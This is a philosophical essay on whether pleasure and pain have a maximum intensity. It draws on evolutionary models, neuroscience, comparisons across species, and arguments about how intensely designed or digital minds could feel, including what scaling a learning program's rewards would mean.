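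Normalization explains how cells with a narrow range can help someone choose between two snacks and later between two houses. It implies a maximum response, R_max, but this is a number of spikes, and the formula would work equally well if that number were higher. These signals may also guide choices without determining how good anything feels, since wanting something is different from enjoying it.

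Adaptation reduces many feelings over time. People who win money or move to a better house often report that the pleasure fades, although researchers dispute how fully their happiness returns to its earlier level. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that repetition can also increase enjoyment, as it does for connoisseurs of food or wine. Injured tissue can also become more sensitive to pain. Even complete adaptation would not limit how intense a feeling is at first. If the pleasure of a new house falls from 80 to 10 within a month, the drop is not evidence about whether it could have started at 800.

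Losing consciousness is the only limit that certainly ends a pain, but the point at which a person faints is a poor guide to the most intense pain they could feel. People usually faint because their blood pressure drops and too little blood reaches the brain. The sight of a needle can cause this in someone who feels almost no pain, while people having cluster headaches often pace, scream and bang their heads without fainting.

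### A model of happiness with a ceiling

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, the economists Rayo and Becker (2007) assume that feelings have a ceiling and work out how natural selection would use the available range. They treat happiness as a tool for comparing possible actions. A 2005 draft of the paper gives the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit. She chooses a strategy, such as climbing a particular tree, and her harvest depends on both the strategy and luck. Her happiness then depends on the harvest. When she chooses, she compares the average happiness she expects from each strategy.

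Her happiness has a lowest and a highest possible level, which Rayo and Becker interpret as a physical limit on the rewards a brain can produce. She also can't tell two strategies apart if the difference in expected happiness is below a small threshold. The model's result depends on both limits. If her happiness had no upper limit, it could rise so steeply with the harvest that she would notice even tiny differences between strategies. She would also choose the best strategy if she could detect any difference in expected happiness, as long as more fruit made her at least slightly happier.

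Given both limits, natural selection favours a happiness function that makes the best strategy feel as different as possible from slightly worse ones. If *V*(*y*) is her happiness with a harvest *y*, and *f* gives the probability density of each harvest, the difference in expected happiness between two strategies is

∫ V(y) [f(y | better) − f(y | worse)] dy.

This is largest when happiness is at its maximum wherever the bracketed expression is positive and at its minimum wherever it is negative. The better strategy makes large harvests more likely and small ones less likely, so the ideal function has a single step, jumping from minimum to maximum happiness at a certain harvest. As her threshold for noticing differences shrinks towards zero, the step approaches the average harvest that the best strategy produces.

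Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 100 and she can't notice a difference of 5 points or less. Her best strategy yields 10 kilograms of fruit on average and a lazier one yields 9. Harvests vary around these averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. If happiness rises evenly from 0 for no fruit to 100 for 20 kilograms, the strategies give her an average happiness of 50 and 45, and she can't tell which is better. If happiness instead jumps from 0 to 100 at 9.5 kilograms, she has a 60 per cent chance of reaching 100 with the best strategy and a 40 per cent chance with the lazier one. The averages are then 60 and 40, a difference she can easily notice.

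The step has to move when conditions change. In a drought, the same strategies might yield 5 and 4 kilograms. If the step stays at 9.5, she almost never reaches it, and the expected values fall to about 1.2 and 0.3. Both strategies feel hopeless to her, and she can't tell which is better. Moving the step to 4.5 brings the expected values back to 60 and 40.

Rayo and Becker use their model to explain why people get used to good and bad fortune. The last harvest is a good guide to this one if conditions persist, and so is the neighbours' average harvest if they share the same weather. The model therefore predicts that people compare themselves with their own past and with their peers. Once their expectations have caught up, only luck makes them happier or unhappier than usual, and bigger harvests do not raise their average happiness.

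None of this shows how intense the highest level of happiness is. Rayo and Becker assume that happiness has finite limits, and label them 0 and 1 because their size doesn't affect the results. If the hunter-gatherer's happiness ran from 0 to 100,000, the best place for the step would still be between the two average harvests. The wider range would help her distinguish strategies only if the smallest difference she could notice did not grow with it. If the range and that smallest difference both became a thousand times larger, she would make the same choices, so her behaviour can reveal how finely she divides her range of happiness but not how intense the feelings at either end are.

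Rayo and Becker explain why the range of pleasure and pain might stop growing. More extreme rewards would improve an animal's choices, but developing a brain that can produce them would take resources. Beyond some point, the animal's descendants would do better by making good use of the range they already have. That point depends on how many resources a wider range would take, which the model does not estimate.

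Taken literally, the step function also implies that people swing between the best and worst feelings they can have, which is not what ordinary life is like. In an appendix, Rayo and Becker consider a smoother version in which any departure from a neutral level of happiness, *V*₀, has a physical cost of (1/*n*)|*V* − *V*₀|ⁿ. If luck follows a bell curve and we measure the harvest in standard deviations, the best happiness function satisfies

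|V − V₀|ⁿ⁻¹ = |y − ŷ|,

where ŷ is the expected harvest. When *n* is 2, happiness rises in a straight line. When *n* is 4, it follows an S-shaped curve, and a harvest 8 standard deviations above expectations feels only twice as good as a harvest 1 standard deviation above. As *n* grows, the curve approaches a step.

Without the separate limits on happiness, feelings in the smooth versions keep getting stronger without limit as outcomes become more surprising, restrained only by the penalty for intense feeling. In the straight-line version, reducing that penalty to a hundredth would make every feeling a hundred times as intense. So the penalty could matter as much as any limit on what cells can do.

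### Whether intense feelings cost too much

Michael Plant has pointed out that producing sensations takes energy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy turn this into an argument against their own hypothesis. If more intense feelings take more energy, natural selection should make feelings only as strong as needed to get an animal to act. A mild pang is enough to send most animals looking for food, so agony at every missed meal would waste energy.

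This is a good reason to expect everyday feelings to be mild, but it applies less well to emergencies. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Doubling that for ten minutes would take an extra 12,000 joules, or about 3 kilocalories, roughly what a grape provides. An animal trying to escape from a predator can easily spare that much energy. Growing and maintaining the extra brain tissue might take more, since the tissue needs energy every day, including days without an emergency.

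Rethink Priorities notes that pain can be so intense that it incapacitates an animal, which is dangerous if the animal needs to run or hide. False alarms would be especially harmful, because the pain would disrupt the animal's behavior when there was no danger to escape. These harms seem more likely than energy use to limit how intense pain can become. But they limit it only to the extent that the worst pain interferes with useful action more than slightly milder pain does.

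The link between intensity and energy is also uncertain. Brain scans show more widespread activity as a person's pain gets worse, which is some evidence that intense pain takes more energy. But part of that activity may come from paying attention to the pain or preparing to respond. More activity also doesn't always mean more feeling, as generalised seizures show.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that many things can make an animal feel better or worse, and that only a few of them usually happen at once. Feelings can therefore stay within a modest range most of the time, but a brain that combines all these influences needs a wider range for the rare occasion when they coincide. If twenty sources of distress, such as hunger, injury and fear for one's young, can each add as much as 5 units of suffering, an ordinary bad day with one or two of them reaches at most 10 units. The brain still needs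 a range of 100 to register all twenty at once.

This shows how a brain could have a much wider range than it normally uses, but the example gives only 10 to 20 times the suffering of an ordinary bad day. A factor of a thousand would require many more sources, or sources whose effects multiply. The reply also assumes that the brain benefits from registering every source at full strength. An animal already running for its life may gain nothing from feeling twice as frightened when a second predator appears. If it has to decide which predator to avoid first, its brain could rescale the two signals, as in divisive normalization, instead of using a wider range.

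Selection might also have little effect on intensity at the extreme. If, as Gómez-Emilsson argues, behaviour stops changing above some level of pain, making the pain ten times worse may neither help nor harm an animal's chances of survival. The extra intensity could then arise by chance and persist. Rethink Priorities reports that people born unable to feel pain almost always die young, which shows that pain is useful but not how intense the worst pain has to be. We know of no population in which people's maximum possible pain differs by a known amount.

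### How other species compare

Jason Schukraft concluded in a 2020 report for Rethink Priorities that humans probably have roughly the same hedonic range as other mammals, rather than a much wider one. His reason was that the brain systems involved in pain and basic emotions are similar across mammals, and so is much of the behaviour that accompanies them.

That is an argument from analogy, because nobody has found a reliable way to measure intensity across species. One promising candidate is gamma oscillations, fast rhythms of brain activity. Some evidence suggests that they track differences in pain intensity in humans and in other mammals. Researchers could use them to tell whether a rat is in more pain today than yesterday. Comparing the rat with a person is harder, because an oscillation of the same strength might accompany a different intensity of feeling in each.

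Greater intelligence doesn't clearly give humans a wider range of pleasure and pain. Someone having an injection knows that it will soon be over and that it serves a purpose, whereas a dog at the vet may feel alarmed and betrayed. Humans can also direct their attention elsewhere, and experiments have found that people who are better at ignoring distractions tend to be less sensitive to pain. But a person with migraines can spend a pain-free day dreading the next attack. Fear of death or a sense of injustice may also make physical pain worse, unless the pain is so intense that the person can't think about anything else.

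An animal's way of life may also affect how much it can feel. Predators prefer injured prey, so prey animals benefit from showing few signs of pain. They may have evolved to hide pain, in which case they could suffer as much as any other animal, or to feel less of it. In highly social species, cries of pain bring help. Rethink Priorities cites a proposal by Barbara Finlay and Supriya Syal that humans have evolved to feel pain in some situations that are not painful for other primates, because visible distress brings assistance. Behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how intense an animal's pain is.

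Schukraft is much less certain about non-mammals, but doubts that any species has only extremely faint feelings. He argues that if insects feel pain, a barely perceptible sensation would motivate them poorly to avoid injury. This assumes that motivation depends on a feeling's absolute intensity. If it depends on how the feeling compares with the animal's other feelings, an insect with pains of intensity 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 might behave like one with pains of intensity 1, 2 and 3.

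Schukraft considers this possibility and finds it strange. We would think something was wrong with a person who was desperate to avoid very mild pains, and he thinks that anyone who separates motivation from intensity needs to give an evolutionary explanation. Rayo and Becker's model suggests a partial one. If an animal's range of feeling and the smallest difference it can notice both shrink by the same factor, its choices stay the same, so natural selection can act only on any other disadvantages of having a larger or smaller range. We don't know whether a real nervous system could detect such small differences.

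Simple animals might instead feel more intensely than humans. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, has suggested that a few active pain neurons might feel like the worst thing in the world to a tiny brain. Rethink Priorities finds little evidence that intensity depends on the proportion of pain neurons that are firing, or that small brains are more likely to have a large proportion firing at once. It adds that an animal with only extreme feelings would make poor decisions, because intense pain is distracting. This suggests that most animals have some milder feelings, but it doesn't tell us how intense their worst ones can be.

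Simple nervous systems probably distinguish fewer levels of pain than complex ones, but their highest level need not be mild. A fly, for example, might need only three levels of pain, which make it carry on, change position or flee. Their intensities could be 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 50 and 100, and the fly would behave the same way in both cases. As brains grew more complex, evolution might have extended the range of intensities or added finer gradations to a range that already included agony.

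These possibilities are hard to tell apart. The Welfare Footprint Institute counts a willingness to sacrifice vital resources to escape pain as one sign that the pain is excruciating. If a crab gives up everything to avoid a shock, the shock outweighs all its other motives. But a mild pain could outweigh those motives too if they are weak.

Experiments on trade-offs have the same limitation. Hermit crabs are more likely to abandon a poor shell than a good one when they receive electric shocks, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the value of the shell rather than reacting by simple reflex. Such experiments could also show how bad a shock is for a crab relative to losing a shell, but not how bad either one is compared with anything a human feels.

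An animal's neuron count isn't enough to work out how intense its pain can get either. If an animal has a millionth as many neurons as a human and maximum intensity is proportional to neuron count, its worst pain is a millionth as intense as ours. If maximum intensity instead grows as the sixth root of neuron count, its worst pain is a tenth as intense, and if the two are unrelated, it could be just as intense. Comparing people can't easily show which relationship is correct, because their neuron counts differ too little. Measuring how much energy an animal's pain system uses would also be ambiguous, since the energy might go towards distinguishing more levels of pain rather than producing more intense pain.

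### Limits that apply only to evolved brains

These limits all depend on what brains are made of or on what helped animals survive. A neuron needs about a millisecond to recover after firing because of how its membrane works, while an electronic component can switch millions of times faster. The skull limits how many neurons a human can have, but a designed system could be much larger. Natural selection works against feelings that leave an animal unable to eat or escape, but a mind built only to feel pleasure or pain would not need those abilities.

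Even if researchers discovered exactly how intense human pain can get, they would not know the maximum for designed minds. But removing a biological limit doesn't guarantee more intense feelings. A computer can store the number 1,000 as easily as 10, and nobody has shown that a system with the larger number in its reward signal would feel more.

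## Whether any possible mind has a maximum intensity

Whether a designed mind could suffer without limit depends on what intensity is. If it is the share of the mind that a feeling takes up, it has a maximum, because no feeling can take up more than the whole mind. It might instead be how strongly the feeling motivates the mind, compared with everything else the mind wants. It might also be the amount of conscious activity involved, or the number of weaker levels of feeling the mind can tell apart, and neither of these has an obvious upper limit. The four accounts differ even on simple cases, such as an exact copy of a brain in pain or a mind that can feel only pain.

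### A share of the mind

In *Mental strength*, Morales (2023) says he thinks all sensory experiences have a quantity in common, which he calls mental strength. It is an experience's felt intensity, or how much of the stream of consciousness it takes up. He uses it to explain why someone who stubs a toe can think of nothing else for a few seconds, and why their worry about being late for work comes back as the pain fades. Strong experiences can weaken others of a quite different kind, as when a vivid daydream makes someone unaware of the room. Morales writes that it is almost as if all the experiences someone has at one moment had to share a fixed total.

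Mental strength is not the same as the intensity of pleasure or pain, because a trumpet blast can fill someone's mind without being unpleasant. But one could treat the intensity of a pain in the same way. If the pain has strength *s* and everything else in the mind has a combined strength *r*, the pain's share is

s / (s + r).

When *r* is 10, a pain of strength 90 takes up 90 per cent of the mind and a pain of strength 990 takes up 99 per cent. The share can't exceed 1, however large the mind is. Humans may already come close to that limit, since a person having a cluster headache has little attention left for anything else. If so, no engineered mind could suffer much more intensely than a person. The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis could still be true, because a mild itch might take up only a hundredth of the mind.

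This account is weak because *s* itself has no upper limit. Raising *s* from 990 to 99,990 increases the share only from 99 to 99.99 per cent. If the pain at the higher value would feel about a hundred times worse, then intensity is *s*, not the share.

A mild pain can also take up a large share of the mind. A toothache often seems worse at night, when there is less to distract from it, but it doesn't become torture. Morales himself points out that giving a weak pain one's full attention does not normally make it excruciating. He concludes that attention can change the strength of an experience only within a limited range. If a mind were built so that its only possible experience was one faint, constant ache, the ache would take up the whole mind. On the share account, it would therefore be as intense as any pain could be, which is hard to believe.

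Morales predicts that people who can't form mental images will get less pain relief from trying to imagine something than people with vivid imaginations. Confirming this would support his view that experiences compete. It would not show that every mind has the same total to share among its experiences, since a larger mind might have more.

### Strength as a motive

Pain makes people pull their hands away, limp and take aspirin, so another option is to identify its intensity with how strongly it motivates them. In *Imperativism* (2015), the philosopher Colin Klein holds that pains are commands of the form "Keep B from E (with priority P)!" B is a part of the body, E is a type of action, and P is a ranking that represents the pain's intensity. On this view, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to keep weight off the ankle.

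Klein and Martínez, in *Imperativism and Pain Intensity*, model this ranking on Autovon, a Cold War telephone network for the US military on which callers with higher precedence could cut off calls with lower precedence. Such a ranking can have a top level, but it makes no sense to ask whether the top level on one network is twice as urgent as the top level on another. If pains work like this, a pain can be the strongest possible in its own mind, but it can't be a thousand times as intense as the strongest pain in some other mind.

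Economists use choices between gambles to measure preferences more finely than a ranking can. They assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, multiplying all these numbers by a positive constant leaves every choice the same, so the strength of a preference is meaningful only relative to that person's other preferences.

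The same holds for machines that learn from reward. An ideal learner chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward,

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t* and γ is a discount on later rewards. If an engineer multiplies every reward by 1,000, the value of every plan also rises by a factor of 1,000. Two plans worth 3 and 2 are now worth 3,000 and 2,000, and the learner still chooses the first.

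Actual learning programs can behave differently after such a change. Many of them explore by choosing partly at random, with the probability of each plan proportional to e^(*V*/*T*) for some fixed number *T*. When *T* is 1, the program chooses a plan worth 3 over a plan worth 2 with odds of about 2.7 to 1. With the larger rewards, it chooses the better plan almost every time. But if the engineer also multiplies *T* by 1,000, the original odds return, because the two changes together only change the units.

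Multiplying only the penalties does change an agent's choices. Suppose a robot gets 5 points for charging its battery and loses 1 point for a burn, so it will accept up to five burns for one charge. If it loses 1,000 points for a burn instead, it will give up 200 charges to avoid one burn. On the motivational account, burns now hurt a thousand times as much. However, an engineer could produce the same choices by leaving the burn at 1 point and cutting the reward for a charge to 0.005. That robot seems indifferent to its battery, not in agony. Similarly, depression can take away a person's interest in food, work and friends without making minor injuries excruciating.

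One could compare minds by assigning the value 1 to each mind's strongest motive. Every mind would then have the same maximum, but only because the scale was defined that way. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

Another way to compare minds is to ask how badly each one wants its pain to stop. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* describes a view on which a desire is as strong as the emotion that accompanies it. If that view is right, the comparison fails, because it would be circular to define the intensity of an emotion by the strength of a desire.

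Morales reports that patients with pain asymbolia say a pinprick feels about as strong to them as it does to others, but they don't find it unpleasant or try to avoid it. Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites a study in which hypnotic suggestion changed how unpleasant a pain was independently of how strong the sensation was. These cases show that the motivation to avoid pain is different from the strength of the sensation, but not that it is different from unpleasantness, because the patients with asymbolia lack both. So motivation may well be part of what makes a pain bad, even though it can't provide a scale that covers all minds.

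### Copying a brain in pain

A larger mind might feel more because more conscious activity goes on in it. Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* that it makes sense to talk of being "more conscious", which some researchers deny. Their argument is about what the word means, and it leaves open whether a more conscious creature would feel a given pain more intensely. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether two pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are. If they could, a hedonist adding up pleasure and pain would have to count degree of consciousness separately from intensity. A pain of level 8 in a mind half as conscious as ours might then count as 4, although its intensity would still be 8.

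The simplest way to double the activity in a brain is to make an exact copy of the brain. Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that copying a brain in severe pain would create a second painful experience. Otherwise, there would be no hedonistic objection to making the copy, and torturing someone would add no pain to the world if a brain in exactly the same state already existed elsewhere. In an infinite universe such a brain almost certainly does exist, so nobody could ever add any pain to the world.

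Copying a brain in pain doubles the number of pains but doesn't change their intensity. If the original brain has a pain of level 8, the copy also has a pain of level 8, and neither has a pain of level 16.

Bostrom then considers gradually turning one mind into two. He assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and imagines building one from copper wire. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation along the middle of every wire and through every other component, so that each half carries its own current. The current flows as before, but the halves can no longer affect each other, and Bostrom argues that this is when one mind becomes two.

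Before the insulation goes in, the computer has enough copper for two minds but only one mind, so extra material doesn't add experience by itself. Doubling each component separately doesn't add experience either, if the paired signals merge again before reaching the next component. A single logic gate is too simple to have an experience, so the result is still one mind with redundant components.

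A brain with twice as many neurons might be like the computer with thick wires, which feels no more than one with thin wires, or like two insulated computers, in which case the extra neurons would add a second subject. The extra neurons could make one subject's pain more intense only if they changed how the brain works, and even then it would matter which neurons they were. Much of the human cortex handles detailed vision, and Shulman and Bostrom note that blind people can apparently be just as aware as anyone else. Doubling someone's visual cortex would be more likely to sharpen their eyesight than to intensify their pain.

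Bostrom also argues that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. He considers a computer whose logic gates have only some probability of giving the right output, but which by luck runs a conscious program without error. The run produces an experience if the gates are almost perfectly reliable, but none if their outputs are pure chance, even when they happen to be right. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience vanishes suddenly at some level of reliability, so he suggests that a run on gates of intermediate reliability might produce, say, 0.85 of a mind.

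Bostrom warns that calling this a less intense experience would be misleading, because the pain feels exactly the same to whoever has it. If its quantity drops from 1 to 0.3, there is less pain in the same sense as when one person suffers instead of two.

His distinction suggests a way to tell intensity from quantity. Suppose someone enlarges a mind while it has a headache. If the headache feels worse to the mind, its intensity has increased. If everything feels the same, the change is more like adding copies. The mind's own report would not settle which had happened, because an engineer could make it report either result. But the two outcomes are different, and a theory that says feeling grows with size has to specify which one it predicts.

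### Counting levels

Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in just noticeable differences. *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market* supports his suggestion that these steps can be used to compare one person's utility with another's, and likens the idea to "one person one vote" with an adjustment for people's needs. Counting these steps may be a fair way to divide resources among people, but it gives strange results as a measure of intensity in designed minds.

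Being able to distinguish more levels of pain does not necessarily make pain more intense, as Knutsson's "cheating" system shows. If intensity were proportional to the number of levels a mind could consciously distinguish, it would have no maximum, because there is no largest number of binary digits with which to represent those levels. Eight digits can represent 255 levels above zero and sixteen can represent 65,535, so switching from eight to sixteen would make the mind's worst pain 257 times as intense.

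Copying a brain can also increase the number of levels. If two copies average their signals and their random errors are independent, the error falls by a factor of √2, which allows about 41 per cent more levels. Counting levels would therefore make the pair's worst pain about 41 per cent more intense, even though the copies have only become more accurate. By the same measure, a mind with one constant pain has a single level above zero, so its pain has an intensity of 1 whether it is a faint ache or agony.

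| What intensity consists in | Every reward multiplied by 1,000 | A brain copied exactly | A mind that feels only one constant ache | Limit in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mind | No change | No change in either brain | Greatest possible intensity | The whole mind |
| Strength relative to other motives | No change | No change in either brain | Undefined, as there are no other motives | Depends on the scale chosen for each mind |
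| Amount of conscious activity | Almost no change | Doubles if both brains count together | Depends on the size of the mind | None |
| Number of distinguishable levels | No change | No change unless the copies pool their signals | 1 | None |

None of the accounts implies that a machine with rewards a thousand times larger feels a thousand times as much. Each larger number takes about ten more binary digits to store, which hardly changes the amount of activity. A signal with possible values of 0, 1 and 2 still has three levels when those values become 0, 1,000 and 2,000. Huge numbers in a machine's reward signal are therefore not, by themselves, a reason to think that it has intense feelings.

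### Limits in principle and limits in practice

Intensity might also be a basic feature of experience. Attention, motivation and brain activity could all affect it without constituting it. Morales holds a similar view, arguing that mental strength is distinct from both attention and what an experience represents.

Morales compares mental strength to temperature, which he says allows rankings but not ratios, so he thinks it is probably meaningless to call a toothache twice as strong as a headache. But temperature does allow ratios on the kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, so a gas at 600 kelvins is twice as hot as one at 300. People could rank temperatures long before physicists understood heat well enough to find that scale. Morales also describes mental strength as rising from zero when an experience begins. Mental strength may lack a ratio scale only because nobody yet has the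 right theory.

If intensity is basic, the concept includes no maximum. We can always describe a worse pain, but being able to describe it doesn't make it possible. The concept of speed includes no maximum either, yet physicists discovered in the twentieth century that nothing can travel faster than light. If there are laws that connect physical processes with feelings, they might include a similar limit, and we could not find it by thinking about the word "pain".

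Even without such a law, every physical mind has a finite amount of matter and energy, so its pleasure and pain can presumably be only finitely intense. There could still be no maximum across all possible minds, just as every whole number is finite but none is the largest. In practice, the resources within reach would set some limit, but how high it would be is an open question.

Heat gives a rough idea of how much activity a mind could sustain. A mind the size of the Earth, with a surface at 90 degrees Celsius, could radiate about 1,000 watts per square metre, or 5 × 10¹⁷ watts in total. If its hardware were as efficient as a 20-watt human brain, that would be enough for the activity of 25 million billion human brains. Light would take about 43 milliseconds to cross it, not much longer than some nerve signals take to cross a human brain, so its parts could still work together at human speed.

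If maximum intensity is proportional to activity, this planetary mind could feel pain 25 million billion times as intense as the worst human pain, and the physical limit is too high to matter for most purposes. If intensity grows as the sixth root of activity, the maximum falls to about 540 times the worst human pain. If each doubling of activity adds only a tenth of the human maximum, the 54 to 55 doublings involved bring it to about 6.5 times. If intensity is the share of a mind taken up by pain, the planetary mind can suffer no more intensely than a person can.

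The number of distinguishable levels has a different physical limit, noise. If a signal's strength carries the information, a thousand times as many levels takes about a million times the power for the same amount of noise. A system that writes the level in binary needs only about ten extra digits. So on the level-counting account, physics would hardly restrict intensity, which is another reason to doubt that intensity consists of levels.

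### Why a heavy tail doesn't show that there is no limit

Even if a lognormal or Pareto distribution fits people's reports of pain, it does not follow that intensity has no maximum. These distributions have no upper end because of their formulas, and they can fit quantities that have a limit. City sizes, for example, have a heavy-tailed distribution, but no city can have more inhabitants than the world has people. A bell curve fitted to human heights also gives a tiny but positive probability to a person ten metres tall.

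The very heavy tail that best matched the survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, a Pareto distribution with *a* equal to 1, has an infinite average. Finite brains can't produce pain with an infinite average intensity, so even if this distribution describes the pains people remember, it must fail at some higher intensity.

A survey is also unlikely to reveal where it fails. Suppose the mildest pain has an intensity of 1, the chance of exceeding *x* is exactly 1/*x*, and 97 people each report one pain. If intensity has no limit, the chance that none of them reports a pain above 10,000 is

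(1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁷ ≈ 0.99.

The results would therefore almost always look the same whether intensity stopped at 10,000 or had no limit. A survey of a million people could detect a limit at 10,000, but it would have the same 99 per cent chance of missing one at 100 million. More reports can rule out low limits, but never all limits. This reasoning assumes that people report intensity accurately, and that the limits of human brains, which are all similar in size and design, are a guide to those of other minds.

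### Whether digital minds could exceed the human range

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could reach bliss beyond that of any human brain. They consider the objection that a feeling may seem to be at maximum intensity once it captures all of a mind's attention and overrides its every other concern. They reply that a larger mind that is "more conscious" could plausibly contain "a greater amount" of maximally intense experience.

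Their reply seems to claim only that the large mind has more of the experience, which leaves the limit on intensity in place. Bostrom himself reasoned earlier that having more of an experience that feels the same is like having more subjects. The large mind could then contain far more pleasure than a person without its pleasure feeling any stronger. This may not matter to someone who cares only about the total, though many small minds might then provide the same total.

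*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* makes a related complaint about the term "super-beneficiary". A super-beneficiary is by definition an individual that gains well-being unusually efficiently, but the first route Shulman and Bostrom list is how fast digital minds can reproduce. A billion digital minds with ordinary feelings could together outweigh a city of humans, even though none of them feels anything more intensely than a human does. This is a fair criticism of how Shulman and Bostrom use the term, but it doesn't affect their separate claim about hedonic range.

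It may also be unclear what would count as exceeding the human range. In the essay series *Welfare and moral weights*, Michael St. Jules argues that comparisons of welfare become vaguer the more two beings differ. He also explores whether other beings could matter more than humans because of capacities humans lack. Aliens might have a state that resembles suffering but involves a kind of self-awareness we don't have, and they might regard human suffering as a borderline case of it. Even if this state mattered more than human pain, it would not have to be a more intense pain.

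A more sophisticated brain would not necessarily suffer in a fuller sense than ours, either. People worked out what "suffering" means from human examples, much as they settled that water is H₂O. Nothing can be more truly water than H₂O, and adding neurons to a human brain would not make it more true that its owner can suffer. A more sophisticated brain could still suffer more intensely, but showing this would need a separate argument.

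Shulman and Bostrom argue that natural selection may have made the pain of injury more intense, second for second, than any pleasure. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every future chance to reproduce. No single meal or mating gains it nearly as much, since starvation takes weeks and each minute of mating produces few offspring on average. An engineer would be free of this evolutionary constraint and could design a mind whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are punishing.

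The argument assumes that the intensity of a feeling corresponds to the strength of the behaviour it causes. That is reasonable within one species, where the pain of a burn and the pleasure of a meal compete to influence the same body's behaviour. It is less reliable for a designed mind, because an engineer can make a machine pursue something with superhuman persistence by changing a few numbers, and the machine may feel nothing stronger. The argument also covers only pleasures that match the worst human pains, not feelings beyond both human extremes. Shulman and Bostrom write only that bliss or misery further outside human experience "might also be possible".

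## Whether pleasure and pain have the same limits

Even if evolution gave animals stronger pains than pleasures, pain might not have a higher limit than pleasure in a designed mind. In his 2012 essay on hedonium, Carl Shulman proposed that hardware could produce the two equally efficiently. He used H for the pleasure produced per joule, or per computation, by hardware optimized for pleasure, and D for the same measure of pain from hardware optimized for pain. "By symmetry, my default expectation would be that H=D," he wrote, in a passage Knutsson quotes.

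H and D are rates per unit of energy, so we can't infer from the thesis how intense any feeling gets. Suppose one joule can produce either a hundred pleasures of intensity 1 or a single pain of intensity 100, each lasting a second. H then equals D, although the pain is a hundred times as intense as each pleasure. Knutsson adds that H and D leave out the difficulty of creating the hardware and its software. Pain machines might be much easier to invent than pleasure machines, even if both ran equally efficiently.

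Someone could also accept that pleasure and pain have equal peaks and equal efficiency, but think that a unit of pain matters more than a unit of pleasure. Peak intensity, efficiency and moral weight are separate questions, and evidence about one is often irrelevant to the others.

### Why evolution may have made pain stronger

Shulman argues on evolutionary grounds that pain may be stronger than pleasure because a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring by more than one mating increases them. Suppose an animal can expect to have four more surviving offspring. A fatal burn would prevent all four. If one mating in twenty produces a surviving offspring, each mating adds 0.05 on average, an eightieth of what the burn prevents. If the intensity of feelings were proportional to these changes in expected offspring, the pain of the burn would be eighty times as intense as the pleasure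 of mating.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding is unconvinced by the objection that success can matter more than death because a powerful man might father dozens of children. Those children come from many matings over many years, whereas a single death prevents all later matings.

But the stakes alone can't determine intensity. Brian Tomasik's essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* points out that burning to death feels much worse than freezing to death, and freezing much worse than dying of a heart attack at night, although the loss of future offspring is similar. He guesses that pain evolved mainly to deter particular kinds of damage. Fire does more damage per second than cold, and there was no selection pressure to make burns hurt less once they were severe enough to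 kill. So the figure of eighty is not a serious estimate, although the general argument that evolution favoured stronger pains still seems plausible.

Evolution may also have made extreme pain easier to cause than extreme pleasure. An animal that found a shortcut to pleasure might stop looking for food or mates, so natural selection favoured safeguards such as boredom and tolerance. Animals don't look for shortcuts to pain, so they had less need for safeguards against them. This could explain why a torturer can reliably produce agony while nobody can reliably produce comparable bliss. A designer with full control of a mind could leave out the safeguards on pleasure.

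Shulman saw "nothing problematic" in the idea of pleasures much more intense than ours. His evolutionary argument gives this view limited support. If natural selection would give animals stronger pains whether or not equally strong pleasures are possible, then finding stronger pains is not evidence that such pleasures are impossible, though it is not evidence that they are possible either.

Designed minds might also face pressures like those that shaped animals. Vinding argues that if intense suffering motivates well, competition between future minds could favour it again. That is a reason to worry about which minds will exist, but it doesn't show that pleasure has a lower limit than pain.

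### Whether the two could be equally efficient

Shulman wrote that the symmetry seems to hold if we use data such as the choices agents make and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson questions how such data could support it, since the available choices presumably come from humans and other animals, whose pains Shulman thinks may be stronger than their pleasures for evolutionary reasons. Counting neurons would help only if we could first identify equal quantities of pleasure and pain, which requires the unit Knutsson doubts exists. Knutsson also finds it unclear whether "optimized" hardware means the best that physics allows or the best that anyone is likely to build.

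Comparing how pleasure and pain work gives better support. Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) lists the processes that make up each one, and most have a counterpart in the other. Pain teaches an animal to avoid what it just did, and pleasure teaches it to repeat it. A person in pain thinks about how to make it stop, and a person enjoying something thinks about how to make it continue. Both can leave strong memories and make it hard to think about anything else. If each process takes as much computation as its counterpart, pleasure and pain should be about equally efficient.

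Some of the processes involved in pleasure and pain differ in kind. Stress hormones, for example, are not simply the opposite of the hormones that accompany pleasure. In Tomasik's dialogue on the dispute, the defender of symmetry replies that such bodily changes are probably a small part of what makes suffering bad. That seems right for a designed mind, which might have no hormones.

The comparison also depends on where the neutral point between pleasure and pain lies. Suppose a learning program receives rewards between 0 and 1. If 0.5 is neutral, the best reward is as far above neutral as the worst is below it. If 0.9 is neutral, the worst reward is nine times as far from neutral as the best. If 1 is neutral, the program can suffer but can't feel pleasure.

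The program's behaviour can't show which of these is correct. Suppose it lives for a fixed number of steps, *T*, and someone adds a constant *c* to every reward. The total for any plan changes from

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

to

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + cT.

Every plan gains the same amount, *cT*, so the same plan still ranks highest. Unless something besides the rewards determines the neutral point, we can't say whether the program's pleasures and pains have equal peaks, or even whether it has both.

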